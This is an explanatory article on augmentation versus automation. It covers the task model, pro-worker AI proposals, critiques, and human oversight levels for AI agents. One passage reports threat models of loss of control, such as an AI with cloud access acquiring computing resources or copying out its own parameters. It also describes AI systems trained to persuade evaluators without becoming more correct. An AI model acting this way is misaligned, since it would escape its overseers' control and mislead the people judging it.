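# Augmentation versus automation as paths for AI's economic value

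## What augmentation, automation and human oversight mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can automate or augment work. Automation means a machine takes over a task that people did before. Augmentation means people do their tasks better, or do new ones, with a machine's help. Economists use this distinction to work out who gains from a new technology. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, care more about autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. The two discussions share many terms, and writers easily switch between them.

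### One job, three arrangements

In customer support by text chat, a customer might write that a parcel never arrived. A person or a piece of software then has to find the order, work out what went wrong, choose a remedy and write back.

AI can help support workers by suggesting replies. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied such a tool among 5,172 support workers. The software followed each chat and offered suggestions in real time. According to the paper, the workers stayed responsible for the conversation and could ignore or edit the suggestions.

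Or the AI can write the reply and pick the remedy, with a person approving both before anything reaches the customer. This can be hard to distinguish from an arrangement in which the AI only makes suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in which software drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of a chat, and the worker could adopt, modify or disregard the draft. With the same software, a worker who rewrites half the drafts is doing the job with help, while one who sends every draft after a glance is only approving the AI's work.

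Finally, the AI can answer alone. Tom Eggemeier, CEO of the customer service software company Zendesk, says AI resolves between 80 and 90% of support interactions at the company's most advanced customers, and people handle the rest (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). Because Zendesk sells the software and chose its most advanced customers, the figure shows what some firms already do, not what is typical.

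Firms mix these arrangements. On Alibaba's shopping platform, a chatbot responds to customers first and passes unresolved cases to a person in the same chat window, so one complaint can be handled by an unsupervised chatbot and then by an AI-assisted person. The law can also require a handover. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California that use AI for customer service must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule helps customers reach a person but does not require anyone to oversee the AI.

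### The task model

Economists analyse such changes with the task model, which treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which requires design, chip and battery manufacture, assembly, quality control, marketing and transport. Firms can assign assembly to craft workers, low-skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots. The paper traces the model to work by Joseph Zeira in 1998, in which growth comes from innovations that shift tasks from labour to capital. Later versions added an opposing effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people.

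A simple example shows how automation and new tasks change workers' share of a firm's spending. Suppose a support centre's work consists of ten tasks, the firm spends the same amount on each, and people do eight of them. Workers then receive 80% of the spending. If software takes over two of their tasks, say looking up orders and issuing refunds, their share falls to 60%. If the firm then adds two new tasks for people, such as auditing the software's refunds and settling the disputes that follow, people do eight of twelve tasks and receive about 67%. A tool that only helps people do their existing tasks, such as a better keyboard, doesn't change these shares.

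Economists call the workers' part of income, in an industry or a whole economy, the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call automation's downward pull on this share a displacement effect and the upward pull of new tasks a reinstatement effect. They attribute slower employment growth in the three decades before the paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

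A share is not the same as a wage, though, and the word "augmentation" is ambiguous here. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use the example of an electrician. An electric cable stripper speeds up a task that electricians already do with hand pliers. A robot that installs cable takes the task away. Ethernet and fibre-optic networks created cabling work that no electrician had done before, and a need for people who understood it. Of the three, only the technology that created new work fully meets their test for "pro-worker" technology, which is that it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

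Suppose a cable stripper doubles the length of cable that an electrician installs in an hour, and competition then cuts the price per metre by 60%. The hour now brings in 20% less than before, so the electrician may well earn less for doing the same task with a better tool. This is why Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo object to "augmenting technology" as a catch-all term. A tool that makes workers better at some of their current tasks can lower their real wages, especially where customers buy little more when the price drops. In their model, new tasks always raise the wages of the workers who do them. The everyday sense of augmentation covers both better tools and new tasks, so calling a technology augmenting does not establish whether workers gain from it.

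### Delegation, agents and supervision

Assistive AI advises or drafts while a person does the work and decides what happens. Delegation means giving AI a whole task and getting back the finished result. Delegating longer tasks usually requires an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software or other tools. Call centres also call their human staff agents, but here the word always means software. A support agent might search the order records, query the courier, issue the refund and write to the customer.

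Definitions of an AI agent differ on whether it must work with little oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, defines an agent partly by its pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent without mentioning oversight, as software that contains at least one AI model and takes actions in some environment. It treats autonomy separately, as the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without the user. Under the safety report's definition, a closely supervised system would hardly count as an agent. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful because it leaves open whether capable systems can do valuable work under close supervision, which people disagree about.

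They make the point with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

- As an operator, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, takes some of the tasks and can take over the others at any time.
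- As a consultant, the user comments on work that the agent plans and carries out.
- As an approver, the user supplies passwords and confirms consequential steps.
- As an observer, the user can read a log of what the agent does and has one control, an emergency off-switch.

Scales like this have a long history, which the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The labels have never been consistent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes Feng and colleagues' scale, on which the "consultant" is the human, and another on which it is an AI that a person calls in when needed.

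Two looser phrases are more common in practice. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a consequential action before it takes effect, as when a support worker has to press "send". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a supervisor follows fifty automated chats on a dashboard. Many real systems fall between the two, requiring approval for large refunds but not for small ones. A good deal then depends on sorting actions correctly, and Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. Both phrases also leave open how carefully the person looks, and studies of human supervisors give some reason to worry about that.

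Loss of control, a far graver matter than a wrong refund, means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues write that for it to happen, a system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources for itself or copy out its own parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying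 on AI for too many decisions.

### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about AI and work tend to merge three questions: what happens to the demand for workers, who performs the task, and who supervises it. The answer to one often doesn't settle the others. People can keep their tasks, for example, and still lose wages or authority.

Cash machines automate a task that bank tellers used to do, handing out banknotes. People don't fear losing control of cash machines, because they follow fixed rules and make no plans, and the bank can switch them off. Automating this task also doesn't determine how many tellers a bank employs. If cash machines make branches cheaper to run, the bank may open more branches and need tellers to staff them.

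The same gap between tasks and jobs appears in customer support. In Tutova's account, Eggemeier expects the human share of the work to keep shrinking because automated work is growing so fast, not because jobs are disappearing, since customers use service more when it is instant. But if workers handle 20% of contacts where they once handled all of them, the number of contacts has to grow fivefold before they have as much to do as before. The effect of AI assistance on jobs is just as uncertain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI suggestions let workers resolve 15% more issues per hour, but they decline to draw any conclusion about employment. A firm whose novices have become more productive might hire more of them, or it might look for a more powerful system to replace them.

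Supervision can also shift from people to machines separately from the task itself. Under its pricing for automated resolutions, Zendesk bills for a conversation only if it stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the answer dealt with the customer's problem, so one machine does the work and another does much of the checking. AI can also direct work that people do. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson imagine an "Aviation Maintenance Automator", a hard hat with cameras and sensors through which AI guides an uncertified technician through the inspection and repair of an aircraft. The technician would do all the physical work under the software's direction, and the airline would no longer need to pay for a trained mechanic's expertise.

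An AI system that only gives advice is harder to classify. Suppose a system recommends which suppliers a company should drop, and a manager makes every decision. This is nominally assistive AI with a human in the loop, but if the manager cannot check the analysis and always follows it, the system is in effect making the decisions. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities that bear on loss of control. They also describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The manager can still refuse the advice or ask someone else. That is a real protection, which would be lost if the system could cancel contracts itself, but its strength depends on how well the manager can judge the advice.

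### Two claims

The hope that people and computers will do best together goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which proposed a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while machines do the routine work in between. Licklider had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He contrasted this partnership with automation, where the people who remain are "there more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to last forever, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he allowed that this might take 10 years or 500.

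Today's version of the hope is that assistive AI can deliver most of AI's economic benefit, and that keeping people in charge of what AI systems do lowers the risk of catastrophe, particularly loss of control. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give one reason to take the first claim seriously: a tool must be almost flawless to replace an expert, but it can fall well short of that and still be worth having as an aid. Others stress the danger of what the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls the Turing trap, in which human-like AI replaces workers, who then lack the power to improve their share of the gains.

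Either claim could hold without the other. If limiting AI to assistive uses means giving up much of its economic value, firms and governments that compete with one another will be tempted to drop the limit. If human authority over AI is mostly nominal, an economy in which AI assists and humans sign off could carry much of the same danger as one that runs on autonomous agents.

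## The economists' case for AI that complements workers

Economists who favour assistive AI argue that it produces larger gains than AI that replaces workers, and that workers keep more of those gains because their labour is still needed. Brynjolfsson (2022) makes both arguments in *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machine intelligence by asking whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks the goal of imitating people has drawn too much effort into replacing them.

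### From bargaining power to political power

Much of a worker's knowledge exists only in that worker's head. Nobody else can own it, and no single person could learn everything that even a medium-sized business needs to know. Employers therefore have to pay many people for what they know, and sometimes give them a say in decisions. Brynjolfsson argues that this spreads economic and political power across society. Once knowledge is digitized, though, a company can own, copy and move it. If software can do what a worker does, the worker has less bargaining power, and more of the income goes to whoever controls the software.

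Wealth then brings political influence. A government could in principle tax the owners and pay everyone else an income, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to object if those in control later cut the payments. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing trap. He compares it with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but he says the winners gained power and reneged.

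The step from wages to politics is less certain. Retired people produce little for the market, yet in many democracies they have defended their pensions by voting. The trap requires the owners' influence to outweigh everyone else's votes, and the history of free trade offers an analogy for that imbalance but doesn't measure it.

### Ancient Greece, fully automated

Brynjolfsson also argues that automation is worth less than people expect. He imagines that the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work of his fellow Greeks. The machines herd sheep, make clay pots, weave tunics, repair carts and bleed the sick. Labour productivity soars and everyone has leisure. But the Greeks still have no antibiotics, and free pots and carts have limited value to them. He argues that most of the value economies have created since then came from goods and services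 that not even ancient kings had.

He adds that median hourly wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, because an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines hired more pilots.

The thought experiment shows that automating a fixed list of tasks can create only limited value, but not that people must do the new tasks. Daedalus's machines are limited to pots and carts only because Brynjolfsson assumes they are. Machines that could also do research might discover antibiotics and then manufacture them. His modern example, Amazon, has the same gap. Reinventing the bookshop created far more value than putting robots behind the tills would have, but selling books online also requires no cashiers.

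Brynjolfsson expects people to stay involved because whole jobs are hard to automate. With Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, he examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. A radiologist, for instance, has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. The study dates from 2018, before today's language models, and Brynjolfsson warns that the past does not guarantee the future.

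### Five types of technology

Daron Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that steering AI towards complementing people has "been my bugbear for almost two decades". He, David Autor and Simon Johnson define the idea more precisely by sorting technologies into five types. They expect all five to raise output per hour, but to have different effects on the value of workers' expertise and on labour's share of income.

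| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of hand pliers | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for newcomers, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
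| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Yes |

Expertise-levelling technology lets less-trained workers do what only experts could do before. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds. Previously, one person drew blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result. The technician gains, but the people who used to do the work now face competition.

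These economists argue that expertise earns money when it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both work to prevent collisions, but in the United States crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while learning to be a controller takes years. The effect of automation on pay therefore depends on which tasks are automated. Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that might write the stories. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that automating a job's most complex tasks tends to lower its pay even as productivity rises, because more people can then do the remaining work.

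New tasks avoid this problem because they create a need for skills that few people have yet and that no incumbent is selling. "Unambiguously" is still slightly too strong, because a new task makes expertise more valuable only if it is hard to learn. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that these were closer to "more work" than to new work, because the skills were abundant or easy to learn.

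### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the scheme to three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a trade with about 161,000 workers in the United States in 2024 and median pay of $79,000. The Aviation Maintenance Automator, the camera-equipped hard hat that directs an untrained technician, would lower pay even if airlines hired more technicians. Some other workers would gain, since pilots would spend less time grounded and people in worse-paid jobs could become technicians.

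The second tool, the AMT Assistant, needs a trained mechanic. The mechanic uploads diagnostic data, photographs and notes, and the software recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and estimates when the plane can fly. It also generates practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. The tool lets mechanics take on rarer and harder faults. But it also helps novices learn faster, and they may then compete for work that used to go to their experienced colleagues.

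AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. Hardly anyone does this work yet and demand is growing, so nobody loses. It is the only one of the three that Acemoglu and colleagues call unequivocally pro-worker, and they admit such tools may be rare. The advantage also fades with time, because the mechanics trained now will become incumbents with no reason to welcome a better training tool.

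Their real examples fit the definition less well. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has an assistant that drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct, which reportedly halves the time a report takes. Whether it also creates new tasks is open to interpretation. A Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that turns text into speech and back, so that they could phone customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', but the chatbot closed that gap, and their overall performance then surpassed that of other couriers. This clearly helped the couriers, but phoning customers was not a new task. Another example, an assistant for cleaners, differs from the app Amazon uses to monitor its delivery drivers mainly in what the employer intends, so "pro-worker" may not describe a technology at all.

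### The historical record of new tasks

Workers' share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, and their share of national income fell from 58% to 52%. Acemoglu and colleagues associate both declines with automation. The figures alone cannot show how much of the fall automation caused, because many of the same factories also faced Chinese competition from the early 1990s.

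The record is more encouraging over a longer period. The labour share rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation, and it is higher in rich countries than in poor ones. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the creation of new tasks for workers. In Britain, weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century as factories displaced them. Wages eventually recovered, though late for the weavers, as railways, new manufacturing industries and offices created skilled work.

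The best-known figure for new work is Brynjolfsson's statement that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. It comes from an early version of *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The US Census Bureau classifies people's answers about their work using an index of tens of thousands of job titles. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index to find new titles. The bureau does not count the workers under each title, so the researchers assumed that an occupation's workers were spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5% of its workers as doing new work. By this method, roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

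A job title can be new to the index without the job being new. "Sommelier" entered only in 2010, when enough people had reported it. The proportional method can also be inaccurate, and the same team has since tested it. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) matched the index to workers' own descriptions of their jobs and found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles added since 1970, where the older method gives about one in three. This suggests that the 60% figure may be too high, but it doesn't overturn it, because the new count does not go back to 1940 and the older method probably errs most for recent titles.

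In the 2026 study, job titles linked to new technology, such as wind turbine erector, account for only about a third of employment in new work. Others, such as conference planner, seem to reflect changing incomes and tastes.

Patents give a more direct test of whether augmenting and automating technologies have different effects. For the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents since 1920 with descriptions of jobs. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled what an occupation produces, and as automating if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. A patent for strengthening fingernails augments nail technicians, for example, and one for automatic mail processing automates mail handlers. To estimate causal effects, they used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict later ones. An occupation with 10% more exposure to augmenting patents gained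 about 0.36% in employment over a decade, while one with 10% more exposure to automating patents lost about 0.42%, and only augmenting patents led to new job titles.

This study is the strongest historical support for the economists' case, because it compares both kinds of technology over eighty years. But automation's damage to employment appears to have grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation has not, although Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough for firm conclusions. The kind of new work being created has also changed. Before 1980 much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. A displaced machinist without a degree could not easily take up most of it.

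The pay premium for new work is modest. In recent data, workers with new job titles earn about 1.8% more than similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, or 3.8% more if the title is linked to technology. Titles added since 2000 pay nearly 5% more than those that existed by 1970, while titles added in the 1970s pay no more. This fits the idea that expertise loses value as it spreads.

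All these studies count new tasks that went to people. Autor and colleagues note that automation may also create new tasks for machines, which they cannot measure. If AI systems can learn a new task as fast as people can, technology could keep creating tasks without creating much work for people.

### Must automation be nearly flawless?

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a replacement must be right almost all the time. They note that nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invented values, and they mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A collaborator can be useful without doing the whole job, as a stethoscope helps a doctor who still makes the diagnosis.

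Autor and Manyika (2025) add in *A Better Way to Think About AI* that automation that nearly works can be worse than no automation. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 froze over and the autopilot disengaged, as its designers intended. The pilots, startled and out of practice at flying by hand, stalled a plane that was otherwise working, and it crashed. Autor and Manyika prefer the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight and leaves the pilot flying the plane. They report that airlines suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with these displays than when planes land themselves.

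The argument fits tasks where mistakes are serious and hard to undo. Automation has a much lower standard to meet in other tasks. Autor and Manyika concede that self-checkouts and automated phone lines spread without being better than the people they replaced. Human experts also make mistakes, so the consequences of their mistakes should be compared with those of an automated system's.

Suppose a person with AI help handles a case for $12 and gets 1% of cases wrong, while the AI alone costs $1 and gets 5% wrong. Using the AI alone saves $11 a case but adds four mistakes per hundred cases, so it is cheaper as long as the average mistake costs less than $275. A firm would therefore automate small refunds but not aircraft inspections. If the AI's error rate drops to 2% and the assisted person's stays at 1%, the threshold rises to $1,100. Once the AI alone is at least as accurate as the assisted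 person, using it alone is cheaper no matter how much a mistake costs.

The argument for collaboration on grounds of reliability weakens as AI becomes more reliable, first in work where mistakes do little harm. It protects workers only while they can catch errors that the machine still makes. Automation can also reach work where mistakes can kill, such as driving. Autor and Manyika, like Acemoglu and colleagues, argue for collaboration but acknowledge that driverless taxis already operate in some cities. In August 2025 Autor and Manyika expected that AI would not be ready to replace experts more generally "for most of the next decade". The argument depends heavily on that forecast.

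An AI collaborator can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, but only if its user can tell when it is wrong. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment in which radiologists did no better on average with an AI tool's predictions, even though the tool alone outperformed two-thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

### Why firms might automate too much

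Brynjolfsson's explanation for why there isn't more pro-worker AI, if it is so valuable to firms, begins with the people who build AI. Copying a human ability is a convenient research project because people already do the task, which shows that it is possible and useful. Inventing a new task is harder to do and harder to assign to a graduate student. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly criticize the field's devotion to artificial general intelligence, which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities.

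One proposed remedy is to change how researchers score AI. *UpBench* (2025) describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI systems working together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues for this approach and treats the practical difficulties as solvable.

Managers have their own reasons to automate. Using a machine for an existing task is simpler than redesigning a business, and the effect is easy to measure. Wages are the largest cost in most firms, and many investors like companies that can grow without hiring. None of this is a market failure in itself. Fortune (2026) reports Acemoglu's view that automation raises productivity only where machines are much cheaper or better than people, and economists would want firms to automate in those cases.

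The market fails when a firm profits from automation that makes the economy less productive. Acemoglu and colleagues point to workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a strong union or know how to make a hit product. Suppose such a worker earns $60 an hour but could produce and earn only $45 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $50 an hour. The firm saves $10 an hour, but society loses $5 because it spends $50 to free labour worth $45. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at highly paid tasks of this kind.

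Pro-worker AI faces other obstacles. The leading AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and start-ups that hope to sell to them or be bought by them do the same. Pro-worker tools may also need years of investment, and workers may not want to learn new methods. Some of these obstacles should shrink if the tools prove profitable.

Governments add to the bias through tax. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on labour income and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first generates payroll taxes and income tax on wages.

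The evidence that the market undersupplies pro-worker AI is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues write that no authoritative estimates exist and call their assessment informal. They also consider whether such tools are just less feasible or less profitable, but doubt that this is the full explanation. In the abstract of the Brookings version of their paper, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment", but in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

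### Nine policy directions

Four of their nine proposals would change what public money buys. Health care makes up about 18% of the US economy and education about 6%. Both depend heavily on public funds and employ many skilled people who make individual judgements, so the government could favour AI that supports nurses and teachers. The government would need its own AI experts to do this well. Research grants could fund the design of AI that helps people decide and learn, and competitive prizes could reward tools that work, without officials having to specify them in advance.

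A fifth proposal would tax the hiring and training of workers at the same marginal rate as investment in equipment and software. This would make labour cheaper relative to a cable-installing robot, but also relative to the AMT Assistant, because the tax would not distinguish technology that replaces workers from technology that helps them.

Three more proposals would change who has power over the technology. Stricter antitrust enforcement would make room for companies with other business models. Unions and other organisations would give workers a say in how employers use AI. New property rights would let people control, or be paid for, the expertise that AI systems learn from them, including employees whose recorded work is used to train the systems that replace them.

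The last proposal is to loosen licensing rules so that a nurse practitioner with good AI tools could take on some of a doctor's work. That would help patients and nurses, but under Acemoglu and colleagues' own scheme it counts as expertise-levelling, and doctors would probably lose out.

Acemoglu said at the paper's launch that AI was not heading towards new tasks and that government could not change this on its own (The Hamilton Project, *Event recap—AI + work*, 2026). He wanted the industry's own researchers to change their priorities.

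## Whether augmentation is a property of the technology or of its use

Acemoglu's appeal to AI researchers assumes that they can tell, while building a tool, whether it will help or replace workers. Other economists doubt this, arguing that one tool can do both and that the outcome depends on who else could do the work, how much more customers buy when prices fall, and how employers respond. A similar doubt applies to autonomy, because the same AI system can run with close supervision or none.

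### One worker's automation, another's opportunity

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, and most study three or four years for it. A phone now finds the best route for free. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) counts this as automation, since the software copies a skill that people already had, and notes that taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But the same software, combined with ride-hailing apps, lets almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. The paper calls such an outcome a Turing transformation, in answer to Brynjolfsson's Turing trap.

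They adapt one of Acemoglu's own models to show when it happens. In the model, a job consists of two tasks, one that only skilled workers do well and one that anybody can do, and the product requires both. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers and have them do both tasks, because splitting the job wastes too much effort.

Suppose one skilled worker produces $100 a day in this way, while two other people earn $40 a day elsewhere. Then AI takes over the skilled task, and all three can spend the whole day on the ordinary one. That would double output to $200 per person, but splitting the job loses 40% of that, leaving $120. The AI costs $30 per person, so each brings in $90. If firms compete for workers, pay for the other two rises from $40 to $90, while the skilled worker, who could earn up to $100 before, now gets $90. Total earnings rise from at most $180 to $270.

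If every available worker were skilled, the same AI would reduce what each produces from $100 to $90. Firms wouldn't adopt it, although the threat of adopting it could still weaken the workers' bargaining position. So an AI's effect depends on how many people lack the skill it replaces. It also depends on competition, and Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains.

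They expect something similar in medicine. AI that diagnoses illness would replace the skill that sets doctors apart, but it might let nurses, who outnumber doctors in the United States by about four to one, take on more of the work. Computers and the internet, by contrast, mostly gave people abilities nobody had before, which is augmentation in the everyday sense, but they increased inequality because they helped educated workers most and displaced many bookkeepers and clerks.

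Acemoglu and colleagues describe ride-hailing in much the same way but don't call it pro-worker, because it cut the pay of existing drivers. They also report much slower growth, with employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs up about 60% between 2000 and 2018. The Uber figure counts people rather than hours, so it exaggerates the growth in work if many drivers work only occasionally. The disagreement is mainly about whose gains and losses should determine the label.

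A newer model suggests that the labels "automation" and "augmentation" may leave out AI's most important effect, which is to simplify tasks. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) let AI automate tasks, augment them by speeding them up, or simplify them by lowering the skill they require. They estimated the model with career data from a survey that has followed Americans since 1979, and used language models to rate what AI could do to each task. In their middle scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of 90th- to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%. Simplification accounts for most of that narrowing, while automation and augmentation raise average wages but barely change who earns more than whom.

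These projections are sensitive to who adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allow for slower adoption by less-skilled workers, the average wage gain shrinks to 0.3%, though inequality still falls. Their result is a reason to doubt the division into augmentation and automation, but it doesn't imply that design is irrelevant, because simplification is also something a technology does to a task.

### Can expertise be both widespread and valuable?

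In 2026, Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the Turing transformation paper, criticized the definition of pro-worker AI. He argued that its two halves conflict, because expanding what workers can do makes expertise less scarce and so tends to make it cheaper.

He compares this with education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, but their advantage disappeared once schools taught everyone. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' scheme, schooling would count as expertise-levelling and its effect on workers would be ambiguous, but hardly anyone thinks universal education was bad for workers.

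The two goals can be compatible if demand for a skill grows faster than the number of people who have it. The United States had 246,000 data scientists in 2024, with median pay of $113,000. Official statistics did not recognise the occupation until 2018. But a technology then counts as pro-worker only while workers with the skill remain scarce, which its designers cannot control. Gans would rather start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists do with pollution from fossil fuels. Acemoglu and colleagues name some market failures, but he finds it hard to connect them to the policies they propose.

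### The arithmetic of demand

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) accepts that a tool can expand what workers are able to do, but argues that the economy determines how the tool affects demand for those workers. Fertiliser, his clearest example, makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers.

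Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that workers' productivity doubles, labour is the only cost, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is *e* at every price, sales are multiplied by 2 to the power *e*. Each unit now takes half as much labour, so total hours of work are multiplied by half that factor.

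| Elasticity | Quantity sold, compared with before | Hours worked, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 0.62 times |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

The same tool could therefore eliminate 38 of every 100 jobs in one industry and add 41 for every 100 in another. These figures count only jobs within each industry. With an elasticity of 0.3, customers also spend 38% less on the product, and spending the savings on other things may create jobs elsewhere, though not necessarily for the same people.

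The calculation doesn't depend on how productivity doubled. A better tool might let people do every task in half the time, or a machine that costs almost nothing might take over half the tasks. Either way, an hour of labour produces twice as much, and the effect on hours worked is the same. The two cases can still differ in which skills remain valuable.

They also differ when the machine takes over all the work. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, automating 90% of the work would cut the price to a tenth, multiply sales by 32 and more than triple the hours that people work. Automating the last 10% would reduce those hours to zero. Customers would probably stop increasing their purchases long before sales grew that much, but whether any work still requires a person depends heavily on what the machine can do.

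Tadepalli's other main example is banking. The number of bank tellers in the United States rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, even as cash machines spread, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Following Oks's *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), Tadepalli argues that cash machines helped teller employment by increasing demand for branches, and that mobile banking later reduced it by making branches less necessary. The figures show that teller jobs could grow alongside cash machines, but the population and the economy also grew over those forty years, so the machines may not have caused the increase.

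Mobile banking is a less convincing example than fertiliser of Tadepalli's point that a pro-worker technology can destroy jobs. He says the iPhone meets Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker technology, but a banking app lets customers make transfers that tellers used to process, which looks a lot like automation.

He thinks research grants and prizes for pro-worker AI will run into trouble, because nobody can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how the economy will reorganise around it. The US patent office, for instance, has a search tool called More Like This that finds inventions similar to one an examiner has already identified. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call it pro-worker, provided examiners use the time it saves to make deeper comparisons and don't just do the same work faster. A prize committee could not know in advance how examiners would use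 that time.

Tadepalli has more sympathy for changes to taxes, competition law and workers' rights, but he sees them as ways to share the gains, not to change AI. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer take a similar view in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024). They blame slow wage growth in the United States mostly on policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, such as letting the minimum wage erode, rather than on technology.

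### What designers can still choose

Acemoglu and colleagues concede that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use existing technology. Designers still make choices that affect how useful a person remains.

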